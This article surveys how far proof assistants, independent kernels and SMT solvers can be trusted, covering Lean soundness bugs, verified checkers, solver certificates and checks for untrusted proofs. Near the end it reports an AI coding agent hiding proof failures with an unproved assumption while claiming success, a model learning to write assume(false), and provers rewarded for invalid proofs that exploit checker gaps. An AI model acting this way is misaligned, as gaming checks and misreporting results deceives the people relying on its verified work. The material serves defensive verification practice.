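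One of these bugs was in the kernel's check for whether something is a proposition. Lean treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal, so it has to stop users from extracting data from a proof. Otherwise, someone could prove "there is a number" once with 0 and once with 1, extract the number from each proof, and conclude that 0 = 1. When the kernel could not fully simplify an expression's type, it classified the expression as not a proposition and no longer blocked the extraction. Nanoda had the same bug and accepted the same false proof. The first fix was incomplete because another file contained a copy of the faulty code.

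A different bug came from the kernel's record of earlier comparisons. If the kernel had found a equal to b, and b equal to c, it recorded that a equals c. This inference is correct, but a direct comparison of a and c can still fail because the kernel's test does not recognise every equality. The result of comparing a and c therefore depended on which comparisons the kernel had already made. A carefully built input exploited this to make the kernel generate an induction principle whose statement did not match its computation rule.

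The remaining problems were outside the logic. Lean counts the references to each object in memory, and on a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory a proof could overflow this counter, corrupt the kernel's memory and eventually produce a proof of `False`. Some Linux releases of Lean also used an old version of GMP, a library for arithmetic on large numbers, that gave wrong answers in rare cases.

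### The dispute over independent checkers

Lawrence Paulson, the original developer of Isabelle, responded to the Collatz episode on 30 July in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026). He argues that Milner's method made stored proofs unnecessary half a century ago. Storing proofs takes a lot of memory, and the supposed benefit is that other programs can check them. But Paulson knew of no case where an independent checker had caught a soundness error that got past a proof assistant's kernel, and nanoda had just missed one.

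Two days later de Moura reported that nanoda had caught all the further mistakes found with OpenAI's help. He linked to fixes for six mistakes. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) classes three of them as soundness bugs or issues and one as a possible soundness issue. The other two are not known to let in false theorems. Only one of the six could affect people who use comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs that may be dishonest. Exploiting the others requires interfering with Lean before it exports the proof.

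| Bug in Lean | Nanoda's result |
|---|---|
| Unchecked parameter (the Collatz "disproof") | Old version accepted it through its own bug; the updated version does not have that bug |
| Six further mistakes found with OpenAI's help | Caught all six |
| Record of earlier comparisons | Caught both false proofs |
| Test for propositions | Accepted the false proof |
| Overflow of the reference counter | Not affected |

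De Moura's report does not quite contradict Paulson. OpenAI's AI systems discovered these bugs, and nanoda then rejected the proofs that exploited them. Nobody has reported that nanoda exposed a false theorem people had already accepted. But readers run a second checker to stop false proofs, not to discover bugs in the first checker, and the record since July shows that an up-to-date nanoda stops most false proofs.

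Paulson also argues that systems like Lean put too much in the kernel. In set theory or the simpler logic of HOL Light, developers start from a few axioms and derive everything else, including inductive types and recursive functions. A mistake in one of these derivations can't produce a contradiction, because the kernel still checks each step. He recommends HOL Light or HOL4 to people whose main concern is soundness, and says Isabelle has had few bugs, but somewhat more than those two.

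The events of 2026 support this argument better than the one against stored proofs. The Collatz bug and Rocq's guard-checker bug both arose in features that HOL Light derives outside its kernel. But a large kernel results from the logic, and a system with a small logic could store its proofs too. A small kernel also does not protect against every bug, since an LCF-style system depends on a compiler and on the software that manages its memory.

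Stored proofs are hard to handle at scale. De Moura says in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) that the current way of running external checkers does not scale to the largest projects. One Lean project already exceeds 50 million lines, and people are proposing libraries of more than a billion. But unless the author had Isabelle record the proof steps, a reader who doubts Isabelle's kernel has to rerun the whole proof with that same kernel.

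### How often two checkers fail together

Suppose that one checker accepts a false proof with probability p₁ and another with probability p₂. The probability that both accept it is

P(both accept) = p₁p₂ + Cov

where Cov is the covariance, which measures how far the two tend to fail on the same proofs. It is zero if their failures are independent. An equivalent form is often easier to use. If q is the probability that the second checker accepts a false proof that the first has accepted, then P(both accept) = p₁q, and the covariance is p₁(q − p₂).

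The following invented figures assume that each checker accepts one false proof in 10,000.

| q | Covariance | Both accept |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 (independent) | 0 | 1 in 100 million |
| 0.01 | 0.00000099 | 1 in a million |
| 0.1 | 0.00000999 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 (always fail together) | 0.00009999 | 1 in 10,000 |

If the second checker accepts even 1% of the invalid proofs that the first wrongly accepts, the chance that both fail is 100 times what it would be if their failures were independent. The second checker is still worth running because it cuts the risk of accepting an invalid proof by a factor of 100. But improving it on proofs that the first checker already rejects would not reduce the joint risk.

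Checkers can fail together even if their developers share no code and never speak to each other, because some rules are harder to get right than others. Suppose 1% of false proofs exploit one subtle rule, each developer has a 10% chance of getting that rule wrong, and developers make no other mistakes. On average, each checker then accepts one false proof in 1,000. If their failures were independent, two checkers would both accept one in a million, but on average they both accept one in 10,000 (1% × 10% × 10%).

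Breitner launched the Lean Kernel Arena, a public test site for proof checkers, in January 2026. By late November it covered 36 checkers, some of them experiments in languages such as COBOL and TeX. Each checker reads exported proofs and has to reject 97 invalid ones and accept 150 valid ones. Twenty-seven checkers accepted no invalid proof, although some of these declined many tests. The other nine accepted at least one, and six of them accepted the same one. The six appear from their names to include two pairs of related programs.

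Two of the six, lazylean and nanoclo, use different programming languages. Lazylean accepted three of the 97 invalid proofs, and nanoclo accepted only two, both among those three. If their failures were independent, the chance that both would accept a randomly chosen invalid proof would be 3/97 × 2/97, or about 0.06%. Both actually accepted 2/97, or about 2.1%, which is about 32 times as high. These percentages are weak evidence about ordinary proofs, because the tests were designed to target difficult cases. But the overlap is what one would expect if some rules are harder than others.

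The lack of a full specification may also lead different checkers to make the same mistakes. In the launch thread, Breitner noted that checker developers had little to work from except the behaviour of Lean's official kernel. A developer who copies that behaviour to pass the tests may also copy the kernel's mistakes. The Arena now has 30 further tests with no expected answer, for corner cases where accepting and rejecting are both reasonable.

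It is also hard to predict which checkers will share a bug. Lean4lean, another checker, is a port of the official kernel and shared the bug behind the Collatz "disproof". Nanoda, a separate implementation, did not have that bug, but it did share the later bug in the test for propositions. Lean's developers believe that lean4lean did not have the later bug.

All of this assumes that false proofs arise by accident. The two bugs behind the Collatz "disproof" were unrelated, so an honest mistake would almost never have triggered both. But someone who designs a false proof can aim it at both checkers, and then q can be close to 1 even when the bugs are unrelated. The attack requires an exploitable bug in each checker and a single proof that can exploit both. Old versions are easier to attack because their bugs may be public. For this reason, the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) urges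 anyone who checks possibly malicious proofs to update nanoda as well as Lean.

Breitner says he has yet to see an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without an explicit request, though such attempts might seem likely if finding a kernel bug is easier than proving the theorem.

### Checkers with their own correctness proofs

Testing and extra checkers make an undetected bug less likely. Proving that a checker accepts only valid proofs would remove a whole class of bugs.

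Breitner first tried something less ambitious. On 30 July he asked Claude to modify nanoda to justify each of its steps in a small LCF-style system for set theory. Each run would come with its own justification, so nobody would need to prove that the checker is always right. The modified checker handled a sizeable part of Mathlib but was too slow for practical use, partly because it had to do extra checks to construct the justifications.

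The attempt did produce a useful tool, lean-inductive-models, which builds any Lean inductive type from a few basic ones and proves that the result follows the expected rules. This is the kind of derivation Paulson recommends. It also caught both false proofs that exploited the kernel's record of earlier comparisons.

Breitner's next checker, con-leche, does have a general proof. Claude wrote both the checker and the proof under his close supervision, and Lean has included con-leche since version 4.35.0, in October. Mathematicians used con-leche, among other checkers, when they rushed to check the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November.

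The theorem about con-leche is that everything it accepts has a model in set theory. A model assigns a set to each type, and assigns to each expression a member of the set for its type. In Lean a proposition is a type and its proofs are the expressions of that type. In symbols, if con-leche accepts e as a proof of t, then

[e] ∈ [t]

where the square brackets stand for the set-theoretic meaning. The proposition `False` has no proofs, so its meaning is the empty set. If con-leche accepted a proof of `False`, the meaning of that proof would be a member of the empty set, which is impossible.

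The argument assumes that the set theory is consistent. It follows a model by Mario Carneiro, who showed that Lean is consistent if standard set theory remains consistent when any finite number of inaccessible cardinals is added. These are infinities too large to construct from smaller sets, and they make the model large enough to contain Lean's hierarchy of types. Some such assumption is unavoidable, because Gödel proved that a consistent system this strong can't prove its own consistency. Set theorists have studied these cardinals for decades, and for most users this assumption is probably the least worrying part of the trusted base.

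Lean's official kernel checked the proof about the new kernel, con-leche, so a bug in the official kernel could have let in a false theorem. But other checkers can recheck the proof. One of the Arena's valid tests is apparently an export of the con-leche project, and many checkers, including nanoda, accept it.

The theorem covers con-leche's algorithm but not the compiler that turns it into machine code or the software that manages its memory and large numbers while it runs. Lean had bugs in these areas in August. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into a Rust program called con-ron. He then used Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust programs in Lean, to prove that con-ron is faithful to con-leche's algorithm.

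Con-leche and con-ron are far from independent. A mistake in their shared algorithm or in the set-theoretic model would affect both, so q would be close to 1 for such an error. But the proof makes these errors unlikely, and most of the remaining risk is in compilers and runtime software, where the two programs differ. De Moura therefore argues that running both gives strong protection, and the reasoning seems sound.

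A consistent checker isn't necessarily useful, since a program that rejected every proof would also be consistent. In the Arena's late-November results, con-leche and con-ron gave no wrong answers, but each declined three of the invalid proofs and six of the valid ones. To check all of Mathlib, con-leche needed about half the computing time of the official kernel, and con-ron needed less than a third.

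Neither proof applies to the official C++ kernel, which most people run by default. Lean4lean comes closest because it follows the C++ code in detail. Carneiro has been working for several years on a proof that Lean4lean implements Lean's logic correctly and that the logic is consistent. In August the consistency proof did not yet cover inductive types, the area of the Collatz bug. De Moura thinks that finishing that part would have exposed the bug. In October he expected the whole verification to be complete within a few months. Breitner wrote on 3 December that, according to rumour, AI had finished the theoretical part but nobody had published it yet.

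The Lean Kernel Arena's page *Checker "lean4lean"* shows that lean4lean rejects all 97 invalid proofs but also seven of the 150 valid ones. If lean4lean is the only one of several checkers to reject a proof, the proof may therefore still be valid.

Lean's developers are also simplifying the official kernel, and Breitner updates con-leche and its proof to match each change. If a change made the logic unsound, he shouldn't be able to repair the proof.

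A proof checker can display a misleading tick even if its kernel is perfect. In September the security company Trail of Bits showed Lean 4.33.1 displaying blue ticks beside a nonsensical "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) stresses that the kernel's soundness was not at fault. The trick exploited a bug in the low-level function Lean uses to extract pieces of text.

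## Automatic solvers and the certificates behind their answers

Most program verifiers accept the answer of an automatic solver instead of producing a proof that a kernel could check. The solver is usually an SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solver, which combines true-or-false reasoning with rules for subjects such as arithmetic. Nobody has proved the correctness of Z3 or cvc5, the two SMT solvers that program verifiers use most. *Sundance* (Shah, Jones and colleagues, 2026) counts about 519,000 lines of code in Z3 and 358,000 in cvc5.

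### From code to query

Shah and colleagues work through a short function for Verus, a verifier for Rust programs. The function takes a list a of whole numbers and returns a number ub at least as large as every element. It starts with ub = 0 and raises ub to a[i] whenever a[i] is larger. Besides the specification, the programmer writes a loop invariant, a statement that should hold at the start of every pass through the loop. Here, the invariant is that every element read so far is at most ub.

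Verus has to prove that the invariant holds at the start, that each pass preserves it, and that it implies the specification at the end. Each of these becomes a separate query. In ordinary notation, the query about a single pass has four lines:

1. 0 ≤ i < length of a
2. for every j with 0 ≤ j < i, a[j] ≤ ub
3. ub′ is the larger of ub and a[i]
4. for some j with 0 ≤ j < i + 1, a[j] > ub′

The first three lines describe the program, and the fourth negates the property Verus must prove. Suppose some j satisfies line 4. If j < i, then line 2 gives a[j] ≤ ub, and ub is at most ub′. Otherwise j = i, and line 3 gives a[i] ≤ ub′. Both cases contradict line 4, so the solver returns "unsat" and every pass preserves the invariant. The real query is about 6,000 lines long, because Verus adds axioms about lists and other standard types.

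If the programmer had typed `<` instead of `>`, line 3 would make ub′ the smaller of the two numbers. The values i = 0, ub = 0 and a[0] = 5 would then satisfy all four lines, giving a concrete example of the bug.

### What each answer supports

| Answer | What the user may believe | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| "unsat" | The claim follows from the query's assumptions, if the solver is right | Whether the query matches the program, and whether its assumptions contradict each other |
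| "sat" | Some values satisfy the query, and anyone can check them | Whether the program can ever reach those values |
| "unknown" | Nothing about the claim | Whether the code is wrong or the solver needs a hint |
| Timeout | Nothing about the claim | The same, and whether more time would help |

A solver can answer "sat" even when the code is correct. If the loop invariant leaves out a fact the proof needs, the solver may find a counterexample that starts from a state the program never reaches. When a query contains statements about "every j", the solver often cannot confirm that its candidate values satisfy all of them, and it reports "unknown" instead of "sat".

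An "unsat" result can also cover less than the user expects. Suppose a program repeatedly adds 1 to an 8-bit counter n, which starts at 0 and wraps round to 0 after 255. The specification requires that n is never 0 after an addition. A bounded checker copies the loop body a fixed number of times, say 100, and uses the solver to test whether any of the resulting values is 0. The solver correctly returns "unsat", but the program violates its specification on the 256th pass. A check based on a loop invariant would find the error. It would assume only that n ≥ 1 before a pass and test whether n can be 0 afterwards, and the solver would return "sat" with n = 255.

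Many security analyses rely on bounded checks. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) gives the example of tools that check whether the running time of compiled code could leak a secret. These tools rule out such leaks only up to a bound, so anyone who reads "no violation found" needs to know what the bound is.

### How often the tools are wrong

Researchers look for solver bugs by fuzzing, or running a program on many generated inputs. In *Once4All*, Sun, Yang and Zhou (2025) took formulas that had exposed old bugs, replaced parts of them with new terms, and gave the results to Z3 and cvc5. When one solver answered "sat" and the other "unsat", they tested the values from the "sat" answer to see which solver was wrong.

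Sun and colleagues tested about ten million formulas and filed 45 bug reports, 43 of which the developers confirmed. Of the 45, 35 were crashes and six were "sat" answers with values that did not satisfy the formula. The other four were wrong verdicts, three in Z3 and one in cvc5. Sun and colleagues call a wrong verdict in either direction a soundness bug, but a verifier accepts a false claim only if the wrong verdict is "unsat". Three of the Z3 bugs had gone unnoticed for more than six years. These counts do not give an error rate for ordinary use, because the researchers built the formulas to expose bugs. Comparing two solvers also misses any mistake that both make.

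In November 2026, Philipp reported further wrong "unsat" answers, including some from Z3 in its default configuration. In one case, Z3 reported that no set B meets three conditions: B is a subset of {0, 1, 2, 3}, it contains 0, and the union of B with itself has four elements. The set {0, 1, 2, 3} meets all three. Verus never sends Z3 queries about finite sets, so this bug could not have affected a Verus proof. Users therefore learn more from which features the bugs affect than from how many bugs there are.

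The annual Competition on Software Verification, SV-COMP, comes closer to measuring an error rate, because it runs whole verifiers on programs with known answers. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026) describes the latest round, which had 36,402 tasks in C and 1,731 in Java. A tool gets 2 points for a correct proof and loses 32 for reporting a faulty program as correct. It gets 1 point for finding a real violation and loses 16 for a false alarm.

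| Verifier | Category and rank | Tasks solved | Wrong proofs | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAutomizer | All C tasks, 1st | 16,550 | 3 | 7 |
| CPAchecker | All C tasks, 2nd | 21,632 | 0 | 4 |
| Symbiotic | All C tasks, 3rd | 16,158 | 3 | 2 |
| iekke | Concurrent C programs, 3rd | 2,473 | 22 | 44 |
| JBMC | All Java tasks, 1st | 1,033 | 13 | 1 |

UAutomizer correctly reported about 11,850 programs as meeting their specification, so about one in 4,000 of its proofs was wrong. JBMC's 13 wrong proofs are about 1% of all its answers, so they are a larger share of its proofs. A tool can score well despite such errors because the penalties are milder than they look. If a tool's proofs are right with probability p, reporting one gains points on average when 2p > 32(1 − p), which means p is above 94%. The threshold for reporting a violation is the same, and a developer of flight software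 would presumably want a much higher one.

Error rates may well be higher on new code, because the tasks are public and the teams see their results before the final run and can fix their tools. The errors can also come from any part of a verifier, such as its model of computer memory, so they are weak evidence about the solvers themselves.

For many C tasks, SV-COMP counts a proof only if another tool confirms a "witness", typically a set of loop invariants that make the proof easier to repeat. The tools that check witnesses also make mistakes. UAutomizer, which won the main contest for checking witnesses of correctness, wrongly confirmed 11 witnesses out of about 74,000 tasks solved. That count depends partly on a vote among the tools, so a mistake shared by most of them would be counted as correct.

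### How a certificate works

A certificate lets a much simpler program check an "unsat" answer. Philipp illustrates this with four constraints on two true-or-false variables, x and y. Each constraint is a clause, a list of alternatives of which at least one must hold:

1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

No values satisfy all four. The certificate shows this by adding two more clauses:

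5. x (using 1 and 2)
6. the empty clause (using 5, 3 and 4)

To check clause 5, the checker assumes that x is false. Clause 1 then requires y to be true, but clause 2 requires it to be false, so x must be true. The last step derives the empty clause. Clause 5 makes x true and clause 3 then makes y true, which violates clause 4. The empty clause contains no literals, so no assignment can satisfy it, and the original four clauses are therefore unsatisfiable.

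DRAT, a common certificate format for SAT solvers, lists the added clauses but not the earlier clauses that justify them, so the checker has to search for those. The LRAT format includes the numbers of the earlier clauses, as in the example, so the checker does no searching and can be small enough for people to prove it correct. Both formats also record when the solver discards a clause, which saves the checker memory.

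SMT certificates also have to justify steps about numbers, functions and other subjects. Suppose a query asserts that a = b, that p(a) is true and that p(b) is false. The SAT part of the solver treats these as three unrelated statements. The certificate adds the lemma "a ≠ b, or p(a) is false, or p(b) is true", and justifies it by the rule that equal inputs give equal outputs. The three assertions rule out all three alternatives, which leaves the empty clause. For arithmetic, the certificate can list a multiplier for each inequality, to be applied before adding the inequalities together. For example, multiplying each of x + y ≤ 2, −x ≤ −2 and −y ≤ −1 by 1 and adding the results gives 0 ≤ −1, a contradiction.

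SMT solvers have no single standard certificate format. Cvc5 can write certificates in CPC or Alethe. CPC has one checker written in C++ and another in Lean, while Alethe supports fewer theories. Shah and colleagues describe Z3's own format as coarse and incomplete. Their solver, Sundance, writes certificates in eDRAT, an extension of DRAT. eDRAT can't express the simplifications that most solvers make before they start searching, but Sundance makes few of them.

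### What certificates cost

Shah and colleagues report that program verifiers do not check solver certificates, partly because producing certificates slows the solver down and can require switching off some of its optimisations. They measured how many queries each solver could answer within 60 seconds, using queries from projects in the verification languages Verus, Dafny and F*.

| Queries from | Z3, no certificates | Z3 with certificates | cvc5 with certificates | Sundance with certificates |
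|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verus | 99.8% | 97.7% | 95.3% | 90.2% |
| Dafny | 98.0% | 66.5% | 69.8% | 73.7% |
| F* | 97.8% | 97.7% | 54.9% | 56.7% |

Sundance solves slightly fewer queries than Z3 on Verus and F*, but on Dafny it fails on almost a third of them. It still does better on Dafny than the other certificate-producing solvers, and it has only 13,612 lines of code. The comparison favours Z3, because people had already verified all these projects with it and would have rewritten any code it couldn't handle. The comparison also excludes queries that use features Sundance doesn't support, which made up 8.7% of the Verus set.

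### What certificates leave open

A certificate is only as trustworthy as its checker, and Philipp found three faulty checkers. One, lrat-check, accepts an empty clause without justification, so it will "verify" that a satisfiable formula is unsatisfiable. Another, drat-trim, parses −010 as the octal number −8, so it treats "variable 8 is true" and "variable 10 is false" as contradictory.

A valid certificate can be for the wrong problem. An SMT query can open a temporary section, whose assertions stop applying when it closes. Philipp gave Sundance a query that asserts x = 1 in a temporary section, closes it, and then asserts x = 2. The correct answer is "sat", but Sundance ignored the section markers, answered "unsat", and produced a valid certificate that x cannot be both 1 and 2. Shah and colleagues had checked the certificate for every "unsat" answer in their evaluation, and all passed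 except one that timed out. Such checks can catch this error only if the checker reads the original query itself.

The translation from program to query can also go wrong. Philipp knows of three soundness bugs in the version of Verus that the project used, all in the part that first reads the Rust code. Each lets Verus accept a false claim about an ordinary program. Z3 correctly answers "unsat" and a certificate for that answer is valid, but the query doesn't represent the program. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) reports that fuzzing led to fifty bug fixes in Frama-C, a verifier for C, and exposed soundness bugs in commercial tools that compare C code with circuit designs. Companies use these tools when they approve a design.

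### The zero-trust project

The goal of Philipp's project was to make Verus results independent of Z3. AI agents, mostly Claude Opus 5.5, wrote all the code and proofs, and a person reviewed the specifications. The agents modified Z3 to write a certificate with each "unsat" answer. If Z3 can't justify a step, the certificate contains an explicit gap, and any answer that depends on the gap fails the check.

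The agents built two checkers for these certificates. They first defined the rules in Isabelle, proved in Isabelle that an accepted certificate implies an unsatisfiable query, and used Isabelle to generate a checker from the definitions. They then wrote a faster checker in Rust and verified it with Verus against a line-by-line copy of the same definitions. A query counts as certified only if both checkers accept its certificate. Queries about fixed-width binary numbers instead go through a single separate checker. A mistake in the shared definitions would carry over to both main checkers.

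Verus relies on Z3, so the proof of the Rust checker at first depended on a solver that the project does not trust. The project therefore certified Verus's Z3 queries too. The checker from Isabelle does not depend on Verus.

Another program checks the last stage of Verus's translation by recomputing each query and comparing it with what Verus sent to Z3. It reported full success throughout its development, but four of six independent reviews found errors in the definitions or software behind it. In the fourth review, the reviewer built a false proof that passed every check because two components interpreted the same symbol differently.

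The project certified all 3,726 queries from 20 Rust packages and validated their translation. Seventeen of these packages are examples from an earlier tutorial or tests that an agent wrote, and the other three are the project's own checkers. The result shows that the method works on the code it was built for, but Philipp does not claim that it would work equally well on other people's Verus code. Checking took roughly 22 minutes in total, compared with 23 for Verus's own run. For one package, however, checking took 545 seconds, about seven times as long as Verus's 75.

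In a separate run on Verus's standard library, the project certified 95.9% of the proof obligations and left 87 to Z3, mostly about real numbers and arithmetic that multiplies variables together. Nobody has shown that any of the 87 is false, but if one is, it could affect many projects, because other Verus programs build on this library. The project's own certified results still assume that the library is correct, and its published list of components that users have to trust includes the library.

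### Proofs that fail after harmless edits

A proof is unstable if a change that makes no logical difference, such as renaming a variable, can make it fail. Each "for every j" statement has infinitely many instances, and the solver has to choose which to try. It chooses by rules of thumb, and a small change can alter its choices, so it may miss the instance it needs and run out of time. A new version of the solver can also make proofs fail. Shah and colleagues report that when Verus moved from Z3 4.12.5 to 4.16.0, proofs broke in its standard library, its tests and six other projects.

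If a sound solver answers "unsat" once, the query is unsatisfiable, even if instability later keeps the same solver from finding the proof again. A stored certificate would preserve that result through a solver upgrade, but it would not help after a code edit that changes the query.

An unstable proof and a real bug can produce the same error message. Mugnier, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of Formal Verification on Software Development*, interviewed 14 experienced Dafny users, one of whom gave this example. A function multiplies a price by a percentage between 0 and 100, divided by 100, and the specification requires a result of at least 0. The code meets this requirement, but Dafny reports that it "could not be proved". The solver has trouble with the multiplication of two variables, so the programmer has to add a hint about the sign of the product.

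How much a failed proof tells a developer depends on how often harmless edits cause one. Let r be the share of edits that introduce a real violation, and s the chance that a harmless edit breaks the proof. If every real violation makes the proof fail, the share of failures that are real is

r / [r + (1 − r)s]

Suppose 1% of edits introduce a violation. If 5% of harmless edits also break the proof, only about 17% of proof failures come from violations. That share rises to about 67% if only 0.5% of harmless edits break the proof. A developer who has mostly seen false alarms could reasonably expect the next failure to be another one, and might then add hints until the proof passes without asking whether the code is wrong.

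Parasuraman and Riley's work on false alarms suggests that users of verifiers would discount real failures in this way, but no study seems to have measured whether they do. Mugnier and colleagues also report from their interviews that developers with a background in formal methods often want to find the cause of a failure, while those with a background in ordinary software engineering may prefer a suggested fix that lets them move on.

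Sound hints are safe because the verifier must prove them too. But most verifiers also let the programmer write an `assume` statement, which they accept without proof. Philipp cites a report of an AI coding agent that suppressed proof failures with an assumption and still reported success. Philipp also cites a study in which a model learned to write `assume(false)`, after which the verifier accepts any claim.

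## Which check to run on a proof from an untrusted author

Proof assistants, like program verifiers, let an author leave a claim unproved, so someone who receives a proof that looks finished needs a way to check whether it is. Lean's reference manual describes four checks, ranging from a glance at the editor to a comparison with a trusted statement using several kernels. The right check depends mostly on whether the author might try to get an invalid proof accepted.

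### Honest and malicious proofs

The manual calls a proof attempt honest if its goal is a valid proof. An honest attempt can still contain mistakes or use tactics that have bugs. Malicious code is designed to mislead the user, exploit a bug or compromise the computer. The manual also counts any unreviewed AI-generated proof as malicious.

This rule is sensible even if AI systems never intend to deceive anyone. Developers commonly train theorem-proving models by rewarding them each time a checker accepts a proof. If a gap in the checker lets an invalid proof through, the reward makes the model more likely to produce that kind of proof again, which can look like an attack even though nobody planned one.

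Much of Lean mathematics has relied on contributors being honest. In May 2025, Rute asked Mathlib's contributors how they guard against false proofs (Rute 2025, *What are all the checks in Mathlib*). Yury Kudryashov replied that, as far as he knew, Mathlib's automatic checks did not cover axioms. The project relied on Lean's warning about `sorry` and on reviewers, who would refuse a new axiom. He added that this works well until someone deliberately tries to fool them.

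Human reviewers also can't check very large numbers of proofs. *The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) settled 22,028,942 questions about whether one algebraic law implies another, with proofs from many volunteers and automatic solvers. Human moderators could not have read all the proofs, so contributors had to submit their work in Lean.

A reader should decide whether a proof might be malicious before opening it. Lean runs a file's tactics while checking it, and tactics can do anything an ordinary program can. Opening a malicious file to look for check marks therefore runs its code, which could tamper with the tools needed for a stricter check.

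### The four checks

| Check | What the user does | What passing establishes | What the user still trusts | What it newly catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tick marks | Looks for the blue double tick, or builds the file without errors or warnings | The kernel accepted a proof based on the definitions, theorems and axioms in the file and its imports | The imported libraries, including their axioms and unfinished proofs | Gaps in this theorem's own proof; honest bugs in tactics |
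| Listing axioms | Runs `#print axioms` on the theorem | The theorem depends only on the listed axioms | The honesty of the libraries' authors | Gaps in earlier results; added axioms |
| Rechecking stored proofs | Builds the project, then runs lean4checker on the compiled files | The kernel accepts the stored proofs when it reads them afresh | That no cunning attacker wrote the code | Errors in Lean's record of what it has checked; code that adds theorems without checking them |
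| Comparator | Writes the statement in a trusted file and compares the proof with it, using several kernels | The proof establishes exactly that statement, from permitted axioms, and every chosen kernel accepts it | The items listed below | Deliberately misleading proofs; bugs in some of the kernels, but not all |

In every row, the user also trusts that the formal statement says what it was meant to say.

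A build can succeed without including the file that contains the main theorem, so the Lean community tells readers in its guidelines to confirm that the file is included. It also asks authors to submit a complete project, which records the required versions of Lean and Mathlib, because a file that compiles on one machine may fail on another.

The axiom list should contain no axioms other than the three standard ones, `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`. A name that includes `_native` means the proof ran a compiled program and accepted its answer. This can be much faster than having the kernel do the calculation, but it adds Lean's compiler to the trusted base. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) notes that bugs in this part of Lean have led to proofs of `False`, and advises people who test AI provers to ban or restrict the feature.

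Comparator is stricter because the person checking the proof supplies the statement. That person writes a "challenge" file containing the theorem with `sorry` in place of its proof. The author submits a "solution" file with the same theorem and a proof. Comparator then works in three steps:

1. It builds the solution in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to stop the code from affecting the rest of the computer.
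2. It exports the proof from the sandbox as plain data, so that later steps don't run any of the author's code.
3. It confirms that the two statements match, including every definition they use, and that the proof uses only permitted axioms. It also has the chosen kernels check the proof.

For proofs that may be malicious, the manual says to add the `--paranoid` option, which runs several separately written kernels. Lean comes with five: the official one, the verified kernels con-leche and con-ron, and the independent checkers lean4lean and nanoda.

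### A ticked theorem with an unfinished lemma

Suppose a project contains these two lines:

`theorem odd_prime (n : ℕ) (h : n > 1) (h' : n % 2 = 1) : n.Prime := by sorry`

`theorem nine_prime : Nat.Prime 9 := odd_prime 9 (by decide) (by decide)`

The first line states that every odd number greater than 1 is prime, with `sorry` in place of a proof. The second applies this lemma to 9, using `by decide` twice to prove, correctly, that 9 is greater than 1 and odd. Nothing is missing from the second line, so the editor shows a double tick beside the false theorem that 9 is prime. Lean warns about the `sorry`, but it attaches the warning to the lemma, which could be in a file the reader never opens.

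Running `#print axioms nine_prime` produces a list that includes `sorryAx`, so the reader knows that the theorem depends on something unfinished. The list doesn't show which lemma has the gap or whether that lemma is true. If that lemma were true, the theorem would be too, but it would still be unproved.

Rechecking the stored proofs would probably not catch a theorem that depends on `sorryAx`, because the kernel treats `sorryAx` like any other axiom and the theorem does follow from it. A reader who runs lean4checker therefore still needs to list the theorem's axioms. Comparator would reject the theorem because `sorryAx` is not a permitted axiom.

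### What remains trusted after the strictest check

When comparator accepts a proof, the user still relies on the following:

- Lean's logic is consistent.
- Comparator itself works correctly.
- The sandbox kept the author's code contained.
- No bug, or combination of bugs, let the same false proof past every kernel.
- The challenge file and everything it imports mean what the user thinks they mean.
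- The user ran comparator under the right conditions. The instructions on Reservoir, Lean's package index, require that the user has not already compiled the solution, since that could have altered the challenge file. They also rule out running comparator from a privileged account.

For new mathematics with long definitions, the challenge file is probably the weakest item on the list.

A rejection doesn't mean that the theorem is false. For example, Comparator can't check proofs that rely on compiled programs, because the kernels it uses have no access to Lean's compiler. According to the manual, some of these proofs are generally trustworthy, so a reader who dismissed them all would trust Lean too little.

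### Equivalent checks in Rocq and Isabelle

In Rocq, the command `Print Assumptions` lists the axioms and unfinished lemmas that a theorem depends on. `rocqchk` (formerly `coqchk`) rechecks compiled files, but it is not an independent checker because it shares code with Rocq's kernel.

Isabelle's command `thm_oracles` shows whether a theorem depends on a skipped proof or on an outside tool whose answer Isabelle accepted without a proof. It doesn't list axioms that the author declared, so a reader has to look for those separately. Rechecking a proof usually means rebuilding the project. A full build fails if any proof is skipped, unless the author has turned on an option that allows this. Neither system seems to come with a standard equivalent of comparator.

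### Whether AI systems submit invalid proofs

In April 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released two versions of a Lean prover, one about a hundred times as large as the other. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao et al., 2025) reported that the small model had solved 13 problems that the large one had not, all from PutnamBench, a collection based on a university mathematics competition. The paper attributed this to a skill that the small model had discovered in training, because it often used a technique that the large model did not.

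Lean users raised doubts the next day in the discussion thread *DeepSeek-Prover V2* (Jiang, 2025). One noticed that the two example proofs in the paper's appendix seemed to prove nothing of substance. Jason Rute agreed that something looked wrong, since the proof he examined ignored most of the problem's assumptions. *LeanTree* (2025) also describes both proofs as incorrect. They contained unfinished steps, and a bug in DeepSeek's roughly ten-month-old version of Lean had suppressed the usual warning. The bug was outside the kernel, which never received the proofs.

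Rute (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, counted at least three invalid proofs, including one from a different benchmark. He concluded that a normal build would have missed them. He concluded the same of lean4checker, which could not recheck the theorems because Lean had never stored them. Listing the axioms would have exposed the problem, since Lean would have reported that no such theorem existed. Ammanamanchi and colleagues suggest that comparator does not address this bug either. That seems doubtful, because comparator must find the theorem in the solution before matching it with the challenge.

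The users disagreed about what was at fault. Rute first described the case as an AI system finding and exploiting a subtle bug in Lean. Patrick Massot replied that DeepSeek was mainly at fault for not confirming that the kernel had accepted the proofs. Others thought the model had simply tried an easy shortcut and been rewarded for it. Rute later admitted that he had been too sensationalist. All these accounts support using a stricter check during training as well as afterwards.

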